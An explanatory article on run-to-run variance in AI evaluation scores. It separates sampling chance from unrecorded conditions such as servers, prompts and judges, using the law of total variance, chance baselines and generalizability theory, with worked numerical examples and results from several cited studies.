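# Unexplained variance in AI evaluations as a sign of missing state

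## Variance in AI evaluations and what counts as missing state

An AI evaluation tests a model using a set of questions or tasks, a procedure for presenting them and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use the scores to choose which model to release, and researchers use them to argue that one method beats another. The same model will often score differently when it takes the same test again, sometimes by more than the improvement that a new paper reports. A score is therefore not quite a fixed property of the model, though developers and researchers tend to treat it as one.

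When a model scores differently on the same evaluation on two occasions, part of the difference is chance, since language models choose their words partly at random. Part may come from a condition that changed in between and that the evaluator did not record, such as which server handled the request or what date the software put into the prompt. An evaluator cannot tell from a single pair of scores how much each contributed. Averaging over more runs reduces the error from chance, but it does not reliably reduce the error from an unrecorded condition, which may stay the same for the whole week of testing and change the week after.

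### Items, runs and sampling

An *item* is one question or task. A *run* is one pass of the model through all the items, and its *score* is usually the fraction of items the model gets right.

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model assigns a number, a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the logits into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. This drawing is *sampling*, and *temperature* sets how random it is. As Real Python explains, the software divides every logit by the temperature before it computes the probabilities:

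p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. Take a vocabulary of just two tokens, with logits 2 and 1. At temperature 1 the likelier token has probability 0.73. At 0.5 it has 0.88, and at 2 only 0.62. At temperature 0 the software skips the draw and always takes the most probable token.

A *seed* is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, so the same seed should give the same draws. The AI company Cohere promises in its documentation that consecutive requests with the same seed will return the same tokens, but warns that updates to the model may invalidate the seed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0, because of how servers do their arithmetic. According to Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other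 than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6, so evaluators of those models cannot set it to 0.

### Run-to-run and prompt-to-prompt variance

*Run-to-run variance* is the variation in score between runs with identical setups. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured it in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from GitHub. They tested three models in two scaffolds (programs that pass the model its task and carry out its commands) at two temperature settings, with ten runs for each of the twelve combinations. The best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation. For example, DeepSWE-preview, in the simpler scaffold, solved an average of 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with a standard deviation of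 1.0 points at both settings.

Evaluators can record much of a system's state and still not know why its scores vary. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) had models write their own harnesses, the programs through which they play *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to work out. The researchers then evaluated one finished harness for GPT-5.6 Sol ten times on the same twenty games. The scores ranged from 43.38 to 55.37, with a standard deviation of 3.99, although the recorded fingerprints of the harness, model profile, provider configuration and game environment were identical every time. According to the paper, "unexposed provider-side changes cannot be excluded". One evaluation dated from August 2026 and nine from September. Excluding the August one only reduces the standard deviation to 3.79, so a one-off change between the two months is probably not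 the main cause. Chance, or something that kept changing during September, could still explain the spread.

*Prompt-to-prompt variance* is how much the score differs between wordings or formats meant to ask the same thing. Messing (2026) warns in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that rephrasing a prompt can shift results enough to reverse the ranking of models. An evaluator who saves the exact wording has recorded this condition, and for some purposes the spread across wordings is what the evaluator wants to measure. A different problem arises when the text that reaches the model changes without the evaluator's knowledge.

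### Splitting the variance in two

Let x stand for all the conditions that the evaluator recorded, and s for everything else that affects the distribution of the model's answers or the score they receive. Together x and s make up the *state*. The model's answer is a draw from

p(answer | x, s)

but the evaluator, who does not know s, sees only the average of these distributions over the values that s happened to take. *Missing state* is the part of s that differed between runs.

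Now let Y be the score of one answer. The law of total variance, a standard theorem of probability, splits its variance under fixed recorded conditions into two parts:

Var(Y|x) = E[Var(Y|x,s) | x] + Var(E[Y|x,s] | x)

The chance part, E[Var(Y|x,s) | x], is the variance of the score across draws with the state held fixed, averaged over the states. The part due to the unrecorded state, Var(E[Y|x,s] | x), is the variance of the expected score across states. This part is zero if s makes no difference to the expected score.

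The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) proves this by splitting the deviation of Y from its overall mean into the deviation of Y from its state's mean and the deviation of that state's mean from the overall mean. Squaring the sum gives the two parts above plus a cross term, which averages to zero because the scores within any one state deviate from that state's mean by zero on average.

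Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the same law with the item in place of s. This separates "data variance", which exists because some items are harder than others, from "prediction variance", which exists because a model answers the same item differently on different occasions. Run-to-run variance on a fixed set of items is all prediction variance. But Wang also counts prompt formatting, settings and the extraction of the answer from the model's text as sources of prediction noise. A large prediction variance may therefore still be partly due to missing state, and splitting it by s separates out that part.

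In a hypothetical example, a provider serves one model from two groups of servers, one of them faulty. The model answers a certain item correctly with probability 0.9 on the working servers, which receive three quarters of requests, and 0.5 on the faulty ones, which receive the rest. The evaluator cannot see which server replied.

| Servers | Share of requests | Probability correct | Variance on these servers | Squared distance from overall mean |
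|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Faulty | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Weighted average | | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Overall the model is right with probability 0.8, so the variance of one answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Of this, 0.13 is chance and 0.03 comes from the server.

A variance of 0.16 doesn't show whether the server affects the answers, because any item that a model gets right 80% of the time has that variance, however many kinds of server handle the requests. If the provider routes each request independently, a million answers to this item will look exactly like a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. To detect the server's effect, the evaluator needs a log of which server produced each answer, or an arrangement in which one server handles many answers together.

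Recording the server would let the evaluator attribute 0.03 of the variance to it, but would not lower the total. *Pinning* the server, or holding it at one known value in every run, can lower or raise the variance. It falls to 0.09 when all runs use sound servers and rises to 0.25 when all use faulty ones.

### Random relative to what

The telephone industry had this problem a century ago. Its factories made millions of parts, no two quite alike, and engineers had to decide which variations were worth investigating. *Quality Control Charts*, a 1926 article by Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories, describes a manufacturer who cannot make identical units however carefully he defines the procedure. He settles for a product that varies no more than a steady system of chance causes would explain.

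Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, defined a chance cause as any unknown cause, so chance depends on what the observer knows. A few years earlier, he wrote, he and his contemporaries had shared the enthusiasm of Alexander Pope's line "All chance is but direction thou canst not see", and had looked forward to a time when a manufacturer could make things exactly as he wanted. By 1931 he had given up that hope, partly because physics had turned statistical. He instead distinguished two kinds of unknown cause for practical use. Some form a constant system, whose combined effect follows the same probability distribution month after month, like the death rate in a large and stable population. The others, which he called assignable causes, do not belong to any such system. He took it as a postulate, supported by several years of factory evidence, that people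 can find and remove assignable causes.

One of Shewhart's cases was a cheaper insulating material. Engineers removed every cause of variation they knew of, then took 204 measurements of its electrical resistance. Shewhart averaged the measurements in groups of four, in the order they were taken, and drew limits within which the averages should stay if only chance was at work. Several averages fell outside these limits. The engineers found several causes and removed them, and in a new series of measurements every average stayed within the limits. They kept looking for a good while afterward but found no further causes.

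The rule is better supported for points outside the limits than for points inside them. Shewhart's production data on about thirty telephone parts showed that points outside the limits lead to causes people can find. He saw that this does not show that points inside the limits have no such cause. For that he offered only the insulation tests and Robert Millikan's measurements of the charge on the electron. The two groups of servers are a counterexample to this second claim. With independent routing, the averages would fall outside the limits no more often than chance allows, but someone could still find a cause with an effect of 0.03 in a server log.

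Structural safety engineers make a similar distinction in different terms. In *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The label therefore depends on the modeller and the means available to them. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) gives the example of a coin toss, which is aleatory for most purposes but epistemic for someone who imagines a physical model with all the initial conditions. Similarly, uncertainty about the choice of server is aleatory for a customer who cannot see it, but epistemic for the provider, who can look it up.

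Even sampling is random only relative to what an observer knows, since someone with the seed and the generator could replay the draws. A workable convention for evaluators is to use the word "chance" only for the sampling draws. *Chance variance* is then the variance that remains when everything in the state except those draws is fixed. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the field, lists sampling, hardware, randomness in the environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variability. Under this convention, only sampling counts as chance, and the other three sources are part of the state even if they look random to an observer.

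Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that a modeller who has mislabelled it may not notice this dependence. Suppose a run has 100 items, all with the probabilities in the table. If the provider routes every request independently, the run's score has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If it sends each whole run to one group of servers, all 100 answers depend on which group it chose, and the standard deviation is almost 18 points. The variance of any single answer is 0.16 in both cases.

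Information theory has a version of this argument. In *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, Crutchfield and Feldman (2001) consider an observer estimating how random a stream of symbols is. The true figure is the entropy rate, the uncertainty in bits per symbol that remains for someone who knows the whole past. The stream's memory, E, is the number of bits that its past carries about its future. They prove that an observer who divides the entropy of blocks of L symbols by L will overstate the entropy rate by E/L, provided L is large enough to reveal the pattern. For example, a sequence that repeats every sixteen symbols has an entropy rate of zero and a memory of 4 bits, so blocks of sixteen would give an estimate of a quarter of a bit per symbol.

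Their observer overlooks the stream's own past rather than a server, but the calculation is much the same. In the server example, an evaluator without the log has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each answer, and an evaluator with the log has 0.60 bits on average. Crutchfield and Feldman also prove the converse, that an observer who assumes too much memory will find a stream more predictable than it is, and they compare this to overfitting. An evaluator who searches ten runs for a hidden variable and keeps whichever variable fits best will likewise find the answers more predictable than they are.

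### Constant bias

An unrecorded condition that never changes adds nothing to the variance. If s has the same value in every run, then E[Y|x,s] is a single number and its variance is zero. Suppose every request in the example reached a faulty server. The model would get the item right half the time, the spread between runs would be what we expect from chance alone, and the score would be 0.4 below what the model achieves on sound servers. This is a *constant bias*. The condition behind it is not missing state, because it did not differ between runs.

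In *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*, Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN, uses the example of two rulers he once bought in a bookshop, whose centimetres had different lengths. Measuring the side of a cube many times with one of them shows how steady the measurer's hand is, but not whether the ruler is wrong.

His own experiment showed the same pattern. He had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, play the same weak poker hand 400 times against each of several opponents, identified only by name. With one male and one female name, the model looked sexist. With ten names, the difference seemed to depend on the particular name, and the model bet more aggressively against Charlotte and less against Emma. When he raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, the bias moved to other names and in some cases changed direction. More repetitions at 0.7 would only have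 increased his confidence in the earlier results.

Messing notes that standard confidence intervals leave out the variance from wording, judge model and temperature, and that they miss the true value more often as the dataset grows. This happens because adding items narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the shift caused by using a single wording.

Pinning has the same drawback. If an evaluator fixes the wording, the server and the temperature, the scores will vary less, but those choices will affect every run in the same way. Their effect will show up only if someone changes them on purpose, or if another laboratory runs the test with different settings and gets a different score.

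## How much variance chance alone predicts

To judge whether scores vary too much between runs, an evaluator first has to work out how much they would vary by chance. Take a fixed set of N items, and let p_i be the model's *pass rate* on item i, the probability that it gets the item right in any one run. The result Y_i is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so its variance is p_i(1 − p_i). That is zero for an item the model always passes or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for an item it passes half the time. The score is the sum of the results divided by N, so its variance is

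Var(score) = [ Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) + Σ_{i≠j} Cov(Y_i, Y_j) ] / N²

Each covariance measures how far two items tend to pass or fail together in the same run. If the draws are independent, every covariance is zero and only the first sum remains:

chance baseline = Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) / N²

Adding items of similar difficulty shrinks this baseline, but not the variance from prompts and judges that Messing describes.

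Many evaluators instead use the pooled formula, p(1 − p)/N, where p is the overall score. It would be correct if every item had the same pass rate, or if every run used a fresh random selection of items. With a fixed set it is too large, because it counts differences in difficulty between items as variation between runs. An easy item adds the same point to the score in every run. The pooled formula exceeds the baseline by the variance of the pass rates across items, divided by N.

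### An example with 100 items

Suppose a model always passes 60 of 100 items, never passes 20, and passes the remaining 20 half the time.

| Number of items | Pass rate | Variance of each result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 |

Dividing the total of 5 by 100² gives a variance of 0.0005, or a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. The average score is 70%, so the pooled formula gives a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100 = 0.0021, or a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

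Suppose the evaluator runs the test ten times and finds a standard deviation of 4 points. That is almost twice what chance predicts, but someone using the pooled formula would see nothing unusual. The usual check is the chi-square test for a single variance. OpenStax's *Test of a Single Variance* gives the statistic as (n − 1)s²/σ², where n is the number of measurements, s² their observed variance and σ² the variance under the hypothesis. Here it is 9 × 16 / 5 = 28.8, with 9 degrees of freedom. Chance would produce a value that high less than once in a thousand tries (p = 0.0007). With the pooled variance, the statistic is only 6.9 and p is 0.65.

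Ten runs are enough to detect an excess of this size, but they give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation above 3.1 points about one time in twenty. With three runs, the same standard deviation of 4 points would give p = 0.04.

The test assumes that the scores are normally distributed, which is a good approximation for a sum of 20 coin tosses. The assumption also seems reasonable for real agents. Bjarnason and colleagues tested their twelve groups of ten runs for normality, and eleven passed, though with only ten scores per group the test can detect only large departures from normality.

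A weak dependence between items is enough to produce the extra variance. If only the 20 undecided items can change, a correlation of 0.12 between their results raises the standard deviation from 2.2 to 4 points. An evaluator would not notice a correlation that weak by looking at any two of those items.

### The same items or new ones

Much of the recent work on error bars for AI evaluations builds on Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from an infinite population of possible questions, because people usually want to know about a skill rather than about those particular questions. The law of total variance then splits the variance of the average score on n questions into a part due to the questions and a random part due to the answers the model happens to give:

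(Var(question means) + average variance of the random part) / n

An evaluator who repeats a fixed test needs only the second term. Someone who wants to predict the score on new questions needs both.

If the model answers each question K times, the variance within questions is divided by K, while the variance between questions does not change. Miller works this out for pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the variance is 1/6 within questions and 1/12 between them. Two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also warns against pooling all K × n answers in one calculation, because answers to the same question are not independent draws from the population.

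Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove chance variation. Doing so makes the measurement more repeatable, but it also changes the behaviour being measured. In a true/false test whose pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from temperature 1 to 0 rounds every pass rate to 0 or 1, and the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. If the pass rates are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average score also rises, from 2/3 to 3/4.

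For questions that the model answers in a single token, without reasoning first, Miller recommends reading the probability of the correct token instead of sampling an answer. This removes the randomness of sampling, so on a fixed set of questions, chance alone predicts zero variance between runs. That makes it a very sensitive test of missing state. If the probability of the same token after the same recorded prompt changes between runs, something other than sampling must have changed it.

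### Estimating the baseline from repeated runs

In most evaluations, the evaluator doesn't know the pass rates and has to estimate them from repeated runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, did this for 16 models from five providers. They took the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, a programming practice site, and asked each model to solve each problem in Python five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one. They set the temperature to 0.3 wherever the provider allowed it, and counted a solution as a pass only if LeetCode's judge accepted it. GPT-4.1 gave no response to one problem under the detailed prompt, so they dropped that problem for all models. That left 99 problems and 15,840 judged attempts.

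With R attempts per problem, and p̂_i the share of them that passed, their two estimators are

within-item variance = (1/N) Σ_i [R/(R − 1)] p̂_i(1 − p̂_i)

between-item variance = s²(p̂) − (within-item variance)/R

where s²(p̂) is the variance of the observed pass rates across problems. The factor R/(R − 1) corrects for the small number of attempts. For a problem with a true pass rate of 0.5, five attempts give an average p̂(1 − p̂) of 0.20 instead of 0.25, and the factor of 5/4 restores the difference. The second estimator subtracts a term because observed pass rates differ between problems partly by luck.

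Omitting such corrections can make an estimate badly wrong. Wang estimated how much two models' expected scores differed from question to question on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using five answers per question drawn from a pool of 1,000. Without the correction, the estimate was still off by about 70% with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions does not remove this bias, which has the same sign on every question and so does not average out.

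Dividing the within-item variance by N gives the chance baseline for one run. These are the results for four of the models under the detailed prompt, calculated from the estimates that Zhou and colleagues report:

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation of one run, chance baseline | Standard deviation of one run, pooled formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 1.1 points | 4.8 points |
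| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1% | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 2.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 2.5 points | 3.9 points |

The baseline is so low because, on average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. GPT-4.1's result is very close to the invented example above. Qwen-Turbo's runs could vary three or four times as much as chance predicts before someone using the pooled formula would notice.

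Zhou and colleagues were mainly concerned with confidence intervals for the average over all five runs. Pooling the 495 attempts of one model into a single proportion gives an interval about 2 times too narrow for predicting performance on new problems (a median factor of 2.05 over 14 models), because five attempts at one problem provide less information than one attempt at each of five problems. For the fixed set, the pooled interval is about 2 times too wide (a median of 1.96), because it counts differences in difficulty between problems as noise. GPT-4.1's pooled interval is 8.6 points wide, but it should be 18.2 for new problems and 4.1 for the fixed set. With the wider intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking could not be distinguished.

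They also calculated how much repetition can achieve. For new problems, going from one run to infinitely many divides the variance of the score by

1 + (within-item variance)/(between-item variance)

They call this the variance ceiling. Its median was 1.34 and it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, so unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by 14% and no model's by more than 23%. They estimate that an evaluator who wants precision should start repeating runs only when a new verified problem costs more than about 3.5 model answers.

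Repeated runs are more useful to an evaluator looking for missing state. On a fixed set of problems their benefit has no ceiling, because the chance variance of the average falls towards zero as the number of runs grows. A single run also cannot reveal the within-item variance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark is to learn the variance components, and they recommend a pilot of two or three runs. A pilot that small gives only a rough estimate. The 95% interval on the ceiling had a median width of 0.54 with two runs and 0.33 with five. The numbers apply to one benchmark at one fairly low temperature, and higher temperatures or more problems of middling difficulty would raise the baseline.

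### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang's prediction noise corresponds to the within-item variance, and data noise to the between-item variance. Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two, which at first seems to contradict the findings of Zhou and colleagues. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the standard error from prediction noise was about twice that from data noise. On SWE-Bench-Verified, in a comparison of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, it was about six times as large.

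Most of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues split the variance of a single model's score, while Wang split the variance of the difference between two models on the same questions. If a question is hard for both models, its difficulty cancels out of the difference, but the randomness of their answers adds up. Temperature also affects the split. Wang found that prediction noise tends to dominate at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, whereas Zhou and colleagues used 0.3. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, with about the same total variance. Lowering the temperature had moved variance from one component to the other, as Miller predicted it might.

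When prediction noise dominates, averaging several answers per question lets an evaluation detect much smaller differences between models. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and with one answer each and no pairing, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 12 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing the questions and averaging the answers lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

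Wang also found that the pass rates fit a beta distribution well, with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's average score. In this distribution, most questions have pass rates near 0 or 1. The average of p_i(1 − p_i) is then p(1 − p)/2, so the chance baseline is half the pooled variance. An evaluator with only one run could use that as a first guess, but it may well be too high. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, the within-item variance was typically only about a quarter of the total.

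Too little variance can also signal a problem. Wang noticed that Llama models running on vLLM, a common program for serving language models, gave more deterministic answers than expected, and thought faulty settings were probably the cause.

### Small samples

Error bars based on the normal distribution rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the normal approximation for large samples, so they become unreliable when there are few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested them on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions, where they knew the true pass rate. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the estimated variance is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, as if there were no uncertainty.

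They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard correction for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely. For a model that gets 20 out of 20 right, the Bayesian interval runs from about 84% to 99.9%.

However, a better interval does not fix a wrong assumption about what varies. In this simulation, Bowyer and colleagues gave every question the same pass rate, which is the assumption behind the pooled formula. The pooled interval that Zhou and colleagues criticise is also a Wilson interval. In their simulations, it almost always contained the true average for the fixed set of problems, but it contained the true average for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

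The baseline is also unreliable in small samples. A model with a true pass rate of 0.9 on an item will pass five times out of five with probability 0.59, which makes the estimated variance for that item zero. Over many such items the errors cancel, because the items with a failure or two get estimates that are too high. They may not cancel when only a few items are undecided, which can happen even in an evaluation with 100 items. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a model like Qwen-Turbo, which had very few undecided problems, their fixed-set interval contained the true value 91.3% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a model like Gemini 3 Flash.

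Evaluators sometimes simulate runs from the observed pass rates instead of using the normal approximation. They should then multiply the simulated variance by R/(R − 1), where R is the number of observed runs. Without this correction, the simulated standard deviation for five runs will be about 11% too low, which makes ordinary variation look slightly larger than chance predicts.

### Real runs against the baseline

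Bjarnason and colleagues do not compare their run-to-run variance with a chance baseline, but their results allow the comparison. For two of their agents, they report how many tasks the agent solves at least once in five attempts and how many it solves every time, and the difference gives the share of tasks with mixed results. If p is the probability that an agent solves a given task on one attempt, and q = p(1 − p), then the probability of a mixed result in five attempts is 5q(1 − q). Since q is never above 0.25, the average q across tasks must lie between 1/5 and 1/3.75 of the mixed share.

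DeepSWE-preview, run in the R2E-Gym scaffold at temperature 1, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five, so 37.4% had mixed results. For runs of 500 tasks, chance alone therefore predicts a standard deviation between 1.2 and 1.4 points. The observed value was 1.5. For Devstral-2 in the simpler scaffold, the same calculation predicts 1.0 to 1.2 points, and the observed value was 1.1. Chance can explain the variation in both groups of ten runs. The pooled formula predicts just over 2 points for both, which would have made the agents look unusually consistent.

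This does not rule out missing state. Repeated runs measure all the variation in an item's results, whatever causes it. In the earlier example with two groups of servers and independent routing, a baseline estimated from repeated runs would include the 0.03 that comes from the server. The estimate is therefore an upper limit on chance variance. It can be far too high at temperature 0, where the true chance variance is zero. DeepSWE-preview's runs varied as much at temperature 0 as at temperature 1, and a baseline estimated from the temperature 0 runs would count much of their variation as chance. The comparison can only catch state that makes items' results rise or fall together within a run. Evaluators can also look for such state by shuffling the run labels.

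Zhou and colleagues made this kind of comparison with Cochran's Q, a test of whether pass rates differ between runs. For a fixed set of items, Q is the same statistic as in the 100-item example, with the baseline estimated from the data. By chance alone, Q summed over the 14 models would be about 56. They found 42.7 with the detailed prompt and 53.8 with the minimal one, so neither showed any sign of excess variance.

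But their run numbers were only labels, because they sent all five attempts at a problem in one batch job and the provider could process the requests in any order. An hour-long server fault would have affected some attempts from every run and lowered all five scores about equally. They say that their model assumes independent attempts, that caching or drift in the serving system would violate this assumption, and that they did not monitor for either. If the provider cached an answer and returned it five times, the within-item variance would look close to zero. They also note that some of what they count as chance comes from LeetCode's judge, since identical programs can pass or fail the time limit on different submissions. To test for independence, they advise recording the time of each request or interleaving the runs.

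## Dividing the variance among recorded conditions

The chance baseline covers one source of variance, the model's random draws. Evaluators often vary other things on purpose, such as the prompt, the temperature or the judge (a model that scores the answers). If they record the conditions that produced each answer, they can calculate how much of the variance each condition accounts for. It makes sense to look for missing state first in the variance that no recorded condition accounts for.

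Researchers in educational testing faced this problem because a pupil's mark on an essay depends on the question and the marker as well as on the pupil, and they solved much of it decades ago. Their method, *generalizability theory*, goes back to a 1972 book by Lee Cronbach and colleagues. Classical test theory had put all error into a single term, but generalizability theory has separate terms for raters, tasks and occasions, as Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) explain in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*. They used the theory to compare two human markers and seven language models on essays by learners of Chinese.

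### How generalizability theory works

The evaluator first decides what the scores should tell apart, which the theory calls the *object of measurement*. This is the pupil in an exam and the model on a leaderboard. The evaluator then identifies the conditions that could have differed without changing what the test measures, such as the wording of the prompt. Each is a *facet*. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters, Kishore (2026) points out that choosing the admissible prompts takes judgement. For example, a paraphrase that adds a scoring criterion makes a different test.

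In a *crossed* design, the evaluator tries every item with every prompt. Each combination is a cell, and the evaluator runs each cell several times. The result of run r on item i with prompt v is then a sum:

Y_ivr = μ + a_i + b_v + (ab)_iv + e_ivr

Here μ is the overall average. The *main effects* are a_i, which is how much easier or harder item i is than average, and b_v, which is how much prompt v raises or lowers the average result across all items. The *interaction* (ab)_iv is the effect specific to item i with prompt v. A prompt might improve results on some items and worsen them on others without changing the average. The *residual* e_ivr is the remaining difference between runs of the same item with the same prompt.

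The theory assumes these terms are independent, so their variances, called *variance components*, add up to the variance of a single result. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* gives an example in which the component for tasks was 0.092 and the component for raters only 0.003. The raters were about equally strict on average, while the tasks differed in difficulty.

To estimate the components, the evaluator divides each source's sum of squared deviations by its degrees of freedom, which gives that source's *mean square*. In an invented evaluation, the true components are 0.10 for items, 0.002 for prompts, 0.02 for their interaction and 0.08 for the residual. The evaluator runs each of 200 items four times with each of five prompts.

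| Source | What its mean square estimates | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | σ²_residual | 0.08 |
| Item × prompt | σ²_residual + 4σ²_item×prompt | 0.16 |
| Prompt | σ²_residual + 4σ²_item×prompt + 800σ²_prompt | 1.76 |
| Item | σ²_residual + 4σ²_item×prompt + 20σ²_item | 2.16 |

The variance components are calculated from differences between mean squares. The second mean square exceeds the first by 0.08, and dividing that difference by four, the number of runs, gives 0.02 for the interaction. The prompt's mean square exceeds the interaction's by 1.60, and dividing by 800, the number of results for each prompt, gives 0.002. Most software now uses restricted maximum likelihood instead, which also works when results are missing. In Kishore's example, the two methods gave the same estimates to three decimal places, and deleting 3% of the ratings at random barely changed the estimates.

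### Projecting the error of a planned evaluation

With the components in hand, the evaluator can predict the error of a design before paying for it. For N items, V prompts and R runs of each cell, the variance of the average score is

σ²_item/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_item×prompt/(NV) + σ²_residual/(NVR)

This is what the formula gives for 200 items with one prompt and one run:

| Component | Variance of one result | Share | Contribution to the variance of the score | Share |
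|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.100 | 50% | 0.0005 | 17% |
| Prompt | 0.002 | 1% | 0.0020 | 67% |
| Item × prompt | 0.020 | 10% | 0.0001 | 3% |
| Residual | 0.080 | 40% | 0.0004 | 13% |
| Total | 0.202 | | 0.0030 | |

The prompt accounts for 1% of the variance of a single result but two thirds of the variance of the score. It moves all 200 items in the same direction, so its effect does not average out the way the effects of individual items do.

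The standard error of this design is 5.5 percentage points. Running the same prompt five times lowers it only to 5.2. Using five prompts once each takes the same 1,000 calls and lowers it to 3.2. Using ten times as many items, with one prompt and one run, would lower it to 4.6.

An evaluator who computed the standard error in the usual way, from the spread of results across the 200 items, would get 3.2 points for the one-prompt design instead of 5.5. The prompt shifts every item equally, so it adds nothing to that spread.

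Which variance terms to include depends on the claim. If the evaluator repeats the same items with the same prompt, only the residual can change, and the score's standard deviation is 2.0 points. This equals the chance baseline if only sampling differs between runs. A claim about how the model would do with other wordings of the same 200 items must also include the prompt and interaction terms, which raise the standard deviation to 5.0 points.

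Kishore shows that the answers to these two questions can differ widely. In simulated data, three models each rated 120 requests written by learners of English, five times with each of four prompts. The five runs of any one model and prompt agreed closely, with values between 0.91 and 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But the *generalizability coefficient* of a single rating was only 0.74. This coefficient is the variance between the requests, divided by that variance plus all the error that could change their ranking, including error from the choice of prompt and model. Five runs of one model and prompt raised it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

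The evaluator must also decide whether a facet is *random*, meaning that its levels represent a larger set, or *fixed*, meaning that they are the only levels of interest. With four prompts and three models, Kishore's coefficient is 0.93 if the models represent language models in general and 0.98 if they are the only raters anyone will use. Both values come from the same data, but the higher one applies only to those three models.

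### Judges, prompts and temperature in real evaluations

Messing applied the theory to real evaluations, including a safety evaluation that used hazardous requests from the AILuminate benchmark. Messing gave 36 requests to each of four models and dropped three refusals to respond, leaving 141 answers. Three judge models each classified every answer as safe or unsafe, eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 calls cost about $12.

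The interaction between item and judge accounted for 43.9% of the variance, the residual for 28%, and differences between items for 18%. Prompt wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The large interaction means that the judges disagreed more about which answers were safe than about how many were. They called 94% of the answers safe overall, and most of the disagreement concerned a small group of borderline cases. The interaction still made up 33% to 45% of the variance when Messing left out any one of the three judges, so no single judge was responsible for it.

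These components show where money is best spent. Compared with one prompt, one judge and one run, a design with three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with all its repeats, would cut it by only another 3% at 120 times the cost. Going from three judges back to one would roughly double the variance of the result.

Messing also tested three models on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, again with five prompts, three temperatures and eight repeats. The answers are either right or wrong, so no judge is needed. Differences in difficulty between questions accounted for 43.4% of the variance, the interaction between question and model for 20.6%, and the residual for 19.8%. The main effect of the prompt accounted for 0.5%, and its interaction with the model for 1.5%.

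Even so, the usual standard error was on average 57% smaller than one that included the choice of prompt. As in the invented example, this is because the choice of prompt shifts the results on many questions at once. Messing's components give a standard error of about 2.4 points from the spread across questions alone. The two prompt components make up only 2% of the variance of a single answer, but including them raises the standard error to about 5.9 points.

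In practice, the wider intervals helped on some evaluations but not on others. On MMLU, the usual 95% intervals and the corrected ones both contained a model's average over all settings 93% of the time. The correction made no difference there because wording mattered little for two of the three models. In the safety evaluation, the usual intervals contained the overall average 80% of the time and the corrected ones 93%. On ratings of political ideology, the figures were 49% and 93%.

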